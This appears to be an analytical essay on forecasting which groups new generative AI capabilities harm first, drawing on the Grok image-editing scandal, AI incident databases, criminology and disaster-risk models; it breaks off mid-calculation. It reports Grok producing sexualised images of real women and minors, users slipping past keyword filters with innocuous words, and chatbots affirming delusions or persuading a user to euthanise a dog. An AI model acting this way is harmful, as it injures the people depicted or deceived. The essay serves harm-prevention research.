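# Forecasting which groups are harmed first by new generative AI capabilities

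## The question and the terms it needs

In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to photos on the social network X. Within days, users were telling xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok's public account was posting the results (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). Could anyone have predicted who the victims would be?

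Regulators already act as though the answer were yes. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) said that xAI and X should have put protections in place at the outset, not after the harm. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, but Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that large platforms' existing duty to manage systemic risks should have helped prevent the scandal. Both criticisms are much stronger if the companies could have foreseen the harm.

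A forecast of who will be harmed has to identify groups, not individuals. A developer cannot know whose photo a stranger will misuse, but it might know that teenage girls, or women who post in public, face more danger than middle-aged men. Much of the difficulty lies in identifying groups more specific than "women and girls", which covers half of humanity.

### Capability, release and safeguard

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines generative AI as AI that produces novel text, images, audio or video. A generative capability is something such a system can newly produce or do for ordinary users, such as editing a photo of a real person on request. The definition specifies ordinary users because a tool can exist before most people can easily get and use it. Tools for making fake nude pictures existed well before Grok, but Imran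 Ahmed, who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that none had been as easy to use or as widely distributed.

Release is when a developer lets people outside the company use a capability. It is often hard to date. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, describes a release in several steps. Grok could generate images from August 2024. From about April 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's account to edit a picture. In July, xAI introduced a model that kept the face in an edited picture closer to the original. The image-editing button followed on December 23 and 24, about eight months after users could first edit photos.

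A safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent or limit harmful use. xAI had filters that checked for words such as "child", and terms of service that banned pornographic likenesses of real people. Users got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". In January the companies added another kind of safeguard by letting only paying subscribers make images through Grok's account. A forecast of harm has to account for safeguards and how well they work, because the same capability, offered to a thousand testers behind working filters, would hurt far fewer people and perhaps different ones.

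### Depicted, deceived, or using the tool

A new tool can harm people in three roles. The person depicted or imitated is someone whose face, body or voice another person reproduces without consent. The person deceived loses money or comes to believe something false because they take generated content to be real or true. The user is someone who operates the system and is harmed through it.

Li and colleagues studied published reports of harm from generative AI and give examples involving people depicted in generated content, people deceived by it, and users. One person was the subject of a fake image without knowing it. Several companies lost money when fraudsters used generated likenesses to pose as their senior executives and deceive people. A chatbot persuaded its user to have their dog put down.

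The dog's owner may have been both a user and a person deceived. The report did not establish whether the advice was wrong, but Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when they classified it, which puts the owner in both positions. Because one person can hold more than one position, a tally by position can add up to more than the number of people harmed.

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of 35 incidents involving generated speech, is the nearest published precedent for the scheme. It sorts people by whether they are the subject of a speech generator, interact with it, suffer due to it or are excluded from it. Someone who answers the phone and believes a synthetic voice counts as interacting with the system. Li and colleagues reserve "interacting" for people who deal with the system directly and on purpose, so they would not count this listener as interacting.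 Keeping "deceived" separate from "user" avoids this ambiguity. The listener never chose the tool, and the developer's account records would not identify them.

Some cases still do not fit the three positions well. Hutiri and colleagues describe journalists who cloned their own voices to expose weaknesses in voice checks like those banks use to identify customers. Nobody lost money in these demonstrations, but in a real theft the customer would be imitated and would also bear the loss, even though the bank believed the clone. Swatting fits even less well. Callers use synthetic voices to report invented threats, and police then force their way into the home of someone who did not use the tool, was not imitated by it and believed nothing it produced. A forecast based only on the three positions would miss that person.

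The position determines where a forecaster has to look. A developer has records of its users and can see how long they spend with a chatbot. It has no such records for most of the people its tool can depict. They may never have opened an account, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that they may not have posted the photographs themselves. They are also hard to count afterwards. When the commissioner's office asked how many of the harmful images showed minors and how many showed adults, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell for its standalone app.

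### Three meanings of "first"

The group "harmed first" can mean the group in the earliest documented case, the group with the largest share of the harm in some opening period, or the group with the highest rate of harm in that period. A group's share is the number of its members harmed divided by the number of people harmed in all groups. Its rate is the number of its members harmed divided by the number of people in it.

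The three can point to three different groups. For example, a photo-editing tool might harm 10,000 people in one country in its first 90 days. All figures in this example are invented.

| Group | People in the group | Harmed in 90 days | Share of all harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with no public role | 70,000,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Women who stream video to the public | 30,000 | 300 | 3% | 1 in 100 |
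| Politicians | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The remaining 2,690 victims come from the rest of the population. If a newspaper reports an altered photo of a minister on the first afternoon, politicians are "first" in that theirs is the earliest documented case, but women with no public role bear most of the harm. A woman who streams is a hundred times as likely to be a victim as one with no public role, yet a developer that looked only at each group's share of the victims would hardly notice her. Share and rate are both worth forecasting, because share shows where most of the harm falls and rate shows who is in most danger.

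Both measures are easy to abuse. A forecaster who may define the groups after the event can always find a small one with an alarming rate. The group "people whom the tool harmed", for example, has a rate of 100%. The groups therefore have to be fixed before release. The unit also has to be fixed, because counts of images are much easier to get than counts of people and can differ greatly from them. Conger and colleagues cite research on a forum for sexual deepfakes that at its peak held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven videos per person. A count of people also leaves out how badly each was hurt. Expected harm includes this by combining the number of people with the chance and severity of harm.

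The initial window is the first 90 days after release, and a first harm is one that occurs within it. The choice of 90 days is a convention, but the window needs some fixed length because almost any prediction of harm will eventually come true without a deadline.

When the window opens can matter more than how long it lasts. If Grok's opened in April 2025, when users could first tell its account to edit a picture, it closed in July and excludes the surge of images at the turn of the year. If it opened with the button on December 23, it ran until March 23, 2026 and includes the whole episode. The sensible rule is to open a new window whenever a release makes a capability much easier to use or brings it to many more people, even if the underlying model is old. This rule still requires some judgment, because release schedules don't include every event that increases interest. Conger and colleagues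 date the surge in interest to December 31, when Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

A ninety-day window also captures fast harms better than slow ones. Abusive images appear within hours of a release, while dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop. Li and colleagues suggest that slow harms such as psychological addiction and isolation may fall largely on users. A short window will therefore tend to undercount users compared with people depicted or deceived, and the groups harmed first are not necessarily those harmed worst.

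### Why the earliest case is a poor guide

When a product has a few hundred users, the first person it hurts may reveal a lot about who is at risk. With hundreds of millions of users, many kinds of harm happen on the first day, including very rare ones. Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, quotes the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller on what they called the law of truly large numbers, which says that even one-in-a-million events will occur in large numbers among 250 million people.

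Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot on the day of its release. A common harm affects one user in 100,000 that day, and a rare harm affects one in 10 million. The common harm then has about 1,000 victims and the rare harm about 10. The chance that the rare harm affects nobody is $e^{-10}$, or roughly 1 in 22,000, so both harms will almost certainly occur that day.

The earliest documented case may not be an example of the most common harm, because nobody logs every case as it happens. The record includes only cases that reached a journalist, the police or a database, and some harms get there much more readily than others. Suppose a new capability harms 1,000 people in a common way and 10 in a rare way on the same day. The first entry in a complete log would be the common harm 99 times in 100. But if reporters hear of one in five victims of the rare harm, because it makes a lurid story,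 and one in a thousand victims of the common harm, they will learn of about two rare cases and one common case. The rare harm then has a two-in-three chance of being the earliest documented case, though it hurts only a hundredth as many people.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, the OpenAI post that gave the estimate, calls such conversations extremely rare. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also found that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, which comes to 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological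 Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These are signs of distress in conversations, and many of these people would have been unwell without a chatbot, so the numbers do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. With so many people showing such signs, one documented case is very weak evidence about which users are most at risk.

An early case can still help identify who will be harmed. Users were asking Grok to undress women by May 2025, and anyone who took those requests seriously could have identified the kind of victim seven months before the surge. They could not have estimated the share or the rate from a handful of cases.

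### Warnings and forecasts

A forecast specifies a group, a harm, a probability and a date. "This could hurt children" is a warning, because it is true of nearly every product that children can reach and nothing that happens afterwards can prove it wrong.

xAI had a warning in its own files. In a privacy assessment of Grok, the company wrote that a language model "could" be used to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It named no group and no date. Given its existing safeguards, it rated the risk from the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as "low", and according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada it did not consider that a large number of users might make them. The kind of harm was there on paper. What it lacked was any estimate of how many people would be harmed, which people, and how soon.

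Words like "could" and "low" also mean different things to different readers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give the standard example in The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). In 1951 American intelligence agencies judged a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia to be "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, took this to mean about 65%, but a State Department official who read the report had assumed much less. When Kent asked his colleagues what the phrase had meant to them, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Gardner (2015) concludes in *Superforecasting* that a forecaster who says "could" or "might" may mean almost anything.

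*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) says that the usual way of measuring accuracy requires a numerical probability and an event defined well enough that people can later settle whether it happened. Lehner and colleagues expect memory to make vague forecasts worse over time, because someone who wrote "fair chance" will tend to remember meaning a high probability if the event occurred and a low one if it did not. People who write such forecasts told them that numbers suggest a precision the forecaster does not have. That worry is reasonable, but an unsure forecaster can give a probability near the middle of the scale, while "could" hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Lehner and colleagues also found a partial remedy for vague forecasts, in which several readers estimate the probability the writer meant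 and the average is scored. This requires a statement about a particular event, so it can't be used on "this could hurt children".

A forecast for the Grok button might have given a 70% probability that users would make sexualised images of at least 1,000 different girls under 18 by March 23, 2026 (the numbers are invented). It would also have had to specify who does the counting, how they judge age from a picture, and whether images made privately in the app are included as well as those posted on X. One such forecast would prove little, because an event with a 70% probability fails to happen three times in ten. A developer that wrote twenty of them before each release would soon have a record that outsiders could check.

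## What incident records show about who is harmed

To estimate the probability that a particular group will be harmed, a forecaster would normally start with a base rate, meaning how often similar harm has happened in similar cases. The main sources for AI are three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They hold enough cases to show roughly how often the victims are users and how often they are other people, but they are much worse at showing which groups face the most danger.

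### How cases reach the databases

AIID depends on volunteers, who typically submit news articles about AI systems that went wrong. A human editor then decides whether each article describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm that involves AI. By the first half of 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). What this small group reads therefore shapes much of what the database contains. The database held 1,460 incidents. Editors group reports about the same event under one number, as its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), describes.

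AIAAIC also relies on people to submit and review cases. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public.

The OECD monitor is mostly automatic. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the monitor with AIID, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but some of the incidents are duplicates. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count an incident again when a lawsuit brings it back into the news months later. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

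Duplicates and trend articles can greatly inflate a count of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and trend articles.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so the pooled data mostly reflect the news stories that the OECD's software selects.

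The databases also describe victims differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists alleged harmed parties by name or by group, and its *Women* page includes an Amazon recruiting tool that reportedly learned to favour men. The OECD monitor uses a short set of general labels. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* lists the affected groups as "Children" and "Other". The entry's machine-written summary gives a total of about 3 million images, of which 23,000 probably show minors. More than 99% of the images therefore come under "Other", and someone who searched the monitor's labels for harm to women would not find the entry.

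### Who was harmed in 499 generative AI incidents

The study by Li and colleagues is the most useful for forecasting because it covers only generative AI and records the victim's relation to the system. They took all 499 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC in which a generative system was at fault, and left out the OECD monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements. For each incident they noted the medium, up to two harms, up to two affected parties and every cause that applied, so the totals add up to more than 499.

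Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the slides for a talk on the study, give the exact counts. These are the eight largest categories of harm:

| Category of harm | Incidents | Commonest form |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation (95) |
| Informational | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
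| Societal and cultural | 80 | Flooding places meant for human work, such as magazine submissions (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money (52) |

The great majority of incidents harmed someone who was not using the system. Autonomy harms affected outside individuals or organisations in all but one case, and political and economic harms affected society in all but one. Only reputational harms tended to affect people or organisations that had chosen to deal with the AI. A single incident could harm both users and outsiders. When a Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, the researchers counted the lawyer as a harmed user and the client as a harmed outsider.

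Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, or 40% of the total. It includes fraud, disinformation, defamation and sexual images made without consent. The next most common causes were problematic collection and use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination (56), in which a system presents false claims as fact. Text systems accounted for 219 incidents, images for 93, video for 76, audio for 49 and mixed media for 62. Hallucination was common among text systems, while malicious use was the leading cause in every other medium. Hallucination was also the most frequent source of harm to people and organisations dealing directly with the AI, whereas malicious use mostly harmed those who weren't dealing with it directly.

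This is a helpful starting point for a developer about to release a voice or image tool, but "outsiders" is a broad category. Li and colleagues include communities and society as a whole among the parties who were not using the system. A fake video of a candidate reasonably counts as harm to society, but that classification does not help predict which people a new video tool will hurt. Their scheme also does not separate the person depicted from the person deceived, since both are outsiders.

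### Why an earlier study found that users suffered most

A year earlier, Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). According to Li and colleagues, the study used language models to classify 639 incident reports and found that the vast majority harmed the individual interacting with the system, and that most of the harms were not malicious.

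The 639 incidents involved AI of every kind, and Li and colleagues think this explains the difference. They seem largely right. Older kinds of AI mostly rank, recommend, classify or steer, and their mistakes often harm whoever is interacting with them. A generative tool produces something its user can use against anyone, and a malicious user wants it for the harm it can do to somebody else. The study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues is consistent with this, since most of the harms it covers also fell on people who weren't interacting with the generator.

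Differences in method could explain some of the gap. A language model did the sorting in one study and two people did it in the other. "Interacting" is also hard to define, since someone who answers a call from a cloned voice could be counted either way. Misuse is also common in data covering all AI, where Allmendinger and colleagues put 43% of 9,001 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. Generative AI may account for much more of the record than it did in 2024, but they do not report it separately, so their figures cannot show whether it does.

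The disagreement matters because forecasters have to choose which past cases resemble the new product. If they assessed an image editor using a base rate from all AI incidents, they could end up expecting most of the victims to be customers.

### Counts by age, sex and other characteristics

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for broader social groups, based on 816 annotations that experts made of AIAAIC incidents in March and April 2024. For harm to human rights and civil liberties, "vulnerable groups" had 40 annotations and "users" had 39. For physical harm, vulnerable groups had 22 and users had 14. Users had the most annotations for autonomy harms, with 29, followed by artists and content creators with 15. As in the study by Velázquez and colleagues, users rank high and the incidents involve systems of every kind.

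These are annotations, and several experts could annotate the same incident, so 40 annotations may describe far fewer than 40 incidents. The groups also overlap. For example, a disabled teenager with a chatbot account is both a user and a member of a vulnerable group. A developer could do little with a forecast that "vulnerable groups" will be harmed, because the label combines people who may be at risk for different reasons.

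*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent count by age. It covers 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. Sexualisation was the main harm to the child in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in 131, together a third of the total. Psychological harms accounted for 409, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The collection also includes incidents involving recommendation algorithms, school surveillance and robotaxis, so it doesn't provide a base rate for generative AI. It doesn't record the country where each incident happened or whether the child had used the system. Because it contains no incidents that affected only adults, it shows which kinds of harm to children are reported most often but not whether children are in more danger than adults.

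The figures for sex and race are older. *AI for All* (2024) linked 189 of 551 AIID incidents to diversity and inclusion. Race was the characteristic most often involved, and gender came second with 60 incidents. These incidents also involve AI in general, not only generative AI, and a ranking that reflects biased classifiers could be quite wrong for a tool that undresses people in photos.

Counting one characteristic at a time can also hide the people most at risk. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can’t Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, point out that some harms arise only from a combination of two characteristics, such as class and skin tone. If the main victims of an image tool are teenage girls, a table with separate rows for women and teenagers will show both groups as moderately affected and hide how badly teenage girls are affected.

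### What the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before a harm becomes an entry in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The chances of passing each step multiply, so a fairly modest disadvantage at every step can make a harm much less likely to appear. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each step, 26% of cases become entries ($0.8^6$). If another has a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do ($0.5^6$), which makes it about 17 times less likely to appear.

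Slow harms are likely to be missed at almost every step of recording. A database of events has no obvious place for a habit that builds up over a year, and AIAAIC's definition specifies that an incident is sudden. Addiction and over-reliance each appear once in the 499 incidents. The 79 cases of addiction among children suggest that slow harm can enter the record, probably when a lawsuit or an official inquiry gives journalists an event to write about. Jiao and colleagues still expect it to be under-counted.

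Shame must keep many other cases out of incident records. People who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam or found a fake nude of themselves have good reasons to tell nobody, though some victims who would never speak to a reporter do file fraud complaints with the FBI. Companies also volunteer very little information. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them.

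All three databases also lean towards English-language news, and what they record depends on press attention, which changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AIID receives more reports when the public is more interested in AI, and that individual cases may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. If so, the record will exaggerate harm in the first weeks after a striking release compared with the same harm a year later, which makes first harms difficult to study.

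An invented example shows how unequal reporting can reverse the order of two groups:

| Group | People harmed | Chance that a case is recorded | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures imitated in fake videos | 200 | 1 in 4 | 50 |
| Pensioners deceived by cloned voices | 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 10 |

The pensioners suffer 25 times as many cases, yet the database has five times as many entries for public figures. In general, if $H$ is the number of people harmed and $r$ the chance that a case is recorded, the less affected group A will appear to be ahead of group B whenever

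$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} > \frac{H_B}{H_A}.$$

Here the left side is 125 and the right side is 25.

The same arithmetic applies to real counts. The 499 incidents include 46 of sexualisation and one of addiction. If each incident represents one person, addiction would be the more common harm as long as a case of sexualisation were more than 46 times as likely to be recorded. This is plausible because addiction is private and gradual. Uneven recording may also distort the finding that outsiders suffer most, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. Velázquez and colleagues also used incident reports but found that most of those harmed were users, so a general preference among journalists for outside victims can't explain both results. A preference for deepfake stories could still explain some of the difference.

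Even a complete set of incident records would not measure how much harm occurred. Li and colleagues coded unclear cases by their worst plausible outcome. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the affected party, which favours harms to society over harms to a single victim. Jiao and colleagues also marked worst cases, but their coders agreed only moderately about when to do so.

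### Base rates without rates per person

Despite those faults, the records support rough base rates by medium and position. For a new image, video or voice tool, a forecaster should start by expecting most recorded incidents to involve deliberate misuse against people who don't use the tool. For a text system, the forecaster should give much more weight to mistakes that hurt users. The evidence is strong enough that a developer who predicts something else should have to explain why, but it does not justify a figure as precise as "83% of victims will be non-users".

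These base rates predict future database entries better than they predict future harm. If a forecaster predicts what AIID will record after a release and then checks AIID, the same filters apply to old and new cases, so much of the bias cancels out. The forecast could score well even if the same victims are missing from both the forecast and the database.

Incident databases can't be used to calculate rates of harm per person, because they count neither the people harmed nor the people in each group. One entry may concern a single lawyer and another 3 million images. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they used AIID to count chatbot failures in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two entries each described a whole class of cases.

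The researchers estimated the trend by combining OpenAI's published percentages with figures for chatbot use, assuming that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT. By their estimate, Americans had about 4 million such conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of which got bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of which did. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The fall in the rate could not be seen in the incident counts, which only went up.

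Missing and imprecise dates also make first harms hard to identify. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, and some of those dates were known only to the month or year. For the rest, more than half of the incidents, they had to use the date under which the database lists the case, which doesn't show whether the harm began within 90 days of a release.

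Better numbers have to come from sources that count people. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys for harms as widespread as sexual deepfakes, and data from the companies for harms too private to reach the news. Clinical records could supplement the company data by adding users who seek treatment.

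## Why a new tool harms some people before others

Incident records show who was harmed by earlier tools. To forecast harm from a new one, a developer also needs a reason to expect that the pattern will repeat or change. Criminologists have studied since the 1970s why thieves take some things and ignore others, and disaster researchers study why the same storm harms some households much more than others. Their theories were developed for other purposes, and they fit image and voice tools much better than chatbots.

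### An offender, a target and no guardian

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime results when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Clarke (1999), in *Hot Products*, a review of theft for the British Home Office, credits them with showing that American burglary rose steeply in the 1970s partly because homes had filled with televisions and other light electronics that a burglar could carry off and sell. Cohen and Felson judged targets, both people and goods, by their value, inertia (how hard they are to move), visibility and accessibility.

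With a generative tool, the offender is whoever types the request, and the target is the person depicted, imitated or deceived. A guardian is anyone or anything that might stop the harm, such as a filter, a moderator or a bank clerk who questions a transfer. Releasing a new tool mostly changes what offenders can do. An image editor lets people who already wanted to humiliate a classmate make a convincing fake without the skill they lacked, but it gives few people that desire. The theory therefore suggests that the first victims will be people someone already wanted to harm, who were safe only because harming them was difficult.

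*Unintentional Consequences* (2025), a study of generative AI and cybercrime, hypothesizes that malicious online activity rose after the public release of generative AI tools, because tools that run in a browser and need little expertise lower the barrier for aspiring criminals. But such a rise could be spread across victims in almost any way, so a forecaster also needs to know how offenders choose their targets.

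The original theory also treated crime as a physical event, with offender and target in the same place, as in a burglary. *Gearing Up Against Crime* (Ekblom, 1997) relaxed this condition because telecommunications let offenders act from a distance. Distance hardly matters to an offender with an image editor, who instead needs a photo of the target that they can find and some reason to look for it.

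### What offenders choose to take

Thieves take some goods far more often than others. Clarke notes that in the United States in 1993–95, theft insurance claims for new cars were twenty times higher for the worst models than for the best. Burglars take televisions but leave microwave ovens that are just as valuable and easy to find. Clarke explains that "hot products", the goods thieves take most often, tend to share six attributes, which he abbreviates as CRAVED. Newman and Clarke later extended the idea to information, which brings it closer to photos and voice recordings. The right-hand column below shows what each attribute means to someone who makes sexual images from photos of real people.

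| Attribute | For a thief | For someone altering a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | The item is easy to hide and hard to identify | The victim may never learn that the image exists |
| Removable | The item is easy to carry | Anyone can copy a photo without taking the original |
| Available | The item is visible and within reach | The victim's photos are public or shared among people the offender knows |
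| Valuable | The item is worth money or status | The image brings status, money or power over the victim |
| Enjoyable | The item is pleasant to own or use | The offender finds the image arousing or funny |
| Disposable | The item is easy to sell | An audience wants to see the image |

Concealability and removability barely distinguish one potential victim from another, because almost any digital photo is easy to copy. The other four vary widely from person to person. Clarke thinks disposability has the most effect on how much thieves steal. He cites a police operation in which officers posed as buyers of stolen cars and apparently caused more thefts nearby. If the same holds for images, a tool that immediately shows its results to an audience, as Grok's public account did, should produce more victims than one that returns them privately. The people most at risk would be those the audience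 already knows.

The idea of a suitable target is harder to apply to voice cloning, because the offender copies one person's voice and takes money from another. A radio presenter whose voice is easy to record may have no relatives with much money, while a wealthy pensioner may have grandchildren who have never posted a video. The suitable target is a pair of people who know each other, one with recordings and one with money, so a forecast that ranks each person separately would miss it.

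In Clarke's data, a large share of thefts does not always mean a high rate of theft relative to sales. In the HMV music store on Oxford Street in London, one of about forty sections accounted for nearly a third of the stolen cassettes but a similar share of sales, so its tapes were no more attractive to thieves than the rest of the stock.

Protective measures also distort the data on which targets people most want. Many American supermarkets kept cigarettes at a separate counter, so shoplifting figures understated how much thieves wanted them. If a developer blocks requests that name celebrities, celebrities may almost disappear from its abuse reports while remaining the people users most want to depict. A later tool without that filter could harm them first.

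### The crime harvest

Designers often release a product with little thought for how criminals might use it. Crime follows, and only then does someone fix the weakness. The criminologist Ken Pease called the crime committed before the fix a "crime harvest", and Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* gives mobile phones as an example.

American phone companies went through the whole sequence in the 1990s, when criminals copied the numbers of other people's mobile phones and made calls at their expense. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, new technology made the numbers much harder to steal and use, and this fraud had almost disappeared by December 1999. Criminals did not simply switch to opening accounts under false names, perhaps partly because organised groups could mass-produce copied phones but not false accounts. Generative tools make mass production easy, which suggests that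 they could lead to a large amount of crime.

How soon crime follows a new product is less certain. Felson divided a product's life into innovation, growth, mass market and saturation, and expected little theft during innovation, when few people own the product and thieves have trouble selling it. Applied directly to AI, this would mean few harms in the first 90 days. But a company that adds an AI tool to a social network with hundreds of millions of users skips the innovation stage. Clarke also suggests that criminals learn faster when a product refines an existing one than when it is completely new, because demand for the stolen version already exists. He says little research has tested this. If Clarke is right, an image editor that improves on existing undressing apps should harm people within days, while harm from a new kind of companion chatbot should build more slowly.

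Methods also spread from a few skilled offenders to many others. Ekblom describes thieves who found they could unlock one model of car by placing a punctured tennis ball over the door lock and hitting the ball. Every car with that lock was then at risk. An AI service applies the same filter to millions of users, so a phrase that gets past it works for all of them until the company changes the filter.

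A company can change a hosted AI service for everyone at once, whereas cars are replaced slowly (Ekblom puts the half-life of Britain's stock at ten years). Misuse of a hosted service can therefore be very brief if the company wants to end it. The company may not be motivated enough, however, because some security measures, as Clarke points out, benefit society while the business pays for them, and a person depicted in a fake image is often not the developer's customer. The developer may have no way to repair models that people run on their own computers.

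### Harm without an offender

Routine activity theory explains who is harmed partly by which targets offenders prefer, so it does not fit many chatbot harms, which may have no offender. When a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot, or a chatbot affirms a confused user's delusion, there may be nobody who wanted to hurt them. The developer may profit from long conversations, but that is different from choosing a victim.

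Disaster research needs no offender, since floods have no motives. The United Nations' definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in its disaster office's glossary, makes risk a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The hazard is the flood, exposure is who lives in its path, vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them, and capacity is what they can do about it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies a similar equation to AI:

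$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}.$$

The multiplication signs in that equation only indicate that the factors interact. An extended version divides the result by the ability to cope. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also defines a threat as a hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability. By this definition, a person with an image editor is a threat, while a chatbot that flatters a delusion is usually just a hazard.

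Landslides show why exposure and vulnerability need separate treatment. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues compare wealthy homes in the canyons of Los Angeles with hillside slums in Rio de Janeiro. Heavy rain can wash away both. The wealthy owners usually have insurance, savings and somewhere else to stay, while a slum household may keep everything it owns on the hillside. Poor families also have less choice about the risk, because the slum may be the only place they can live within reach of work. Similarly, a person with a therapist and close friends may be able to stop using a chatbot easily, while someone with neither may give up much more by stopping.

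Researchers who assess AI often combine exposure and sensitivity too early. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines vulnerability as the two together and reports 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable different parties are to 24 risks. The experts rated two broad categories of people and institutions, including AI users, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. Like the label "vulnerable groups" in the incident counts, these ratings mix people who use AI a lot with people who would suffer badly from a single failure. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) separates exposure from vulnerability and lists ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the attributes that can make people vulnerable. This is more useful, although each attribute still covers millions of people.

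The comparison with disasters has limits. Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability in relation to a discrete and identifiable event, but dependence on a chatbot has no clear date. Unlike a flood, a chatbot also responds to what people write, so two people using the same one can face quite different hazards. Someone who already holds a delusion, for example, may prompt replies that make it worse.

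### The expected harm formula

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines AI risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the severity of its outcome, as international safety standards do. To compare groups, a forecaster also has to include their size. The expected harm to group $g$ is

$$E_g = N_g \times p_g \times s_g,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, $p_g$ is the chance that each is harmed during the initial window and $s_g$ is the average severity of the harm. Because a person can escape harm in two ways, it helps to split the chance into two parts:

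$$p_g = a_g \times b_g.$$

Here $a_g$ is the chance that somebody tries to harm a given member of the group, and $b_g$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Exposure and offenders' motives mainly affect $a_g$, guardians and safeguards mainly affect $b_g$, and vulnerability affects $s_g$.

Suppose a country has 1.5 million girls aged 13 to 17. In the 90 days after an image editor comes out, someone tries to make a sexual image of one girl in 1,000, and 40% of those who try succeed. Severity is 6 on a scale where 1 is an embarrassing fake that the victim gets over within a week. All of these numbers are invented. The expected harm is

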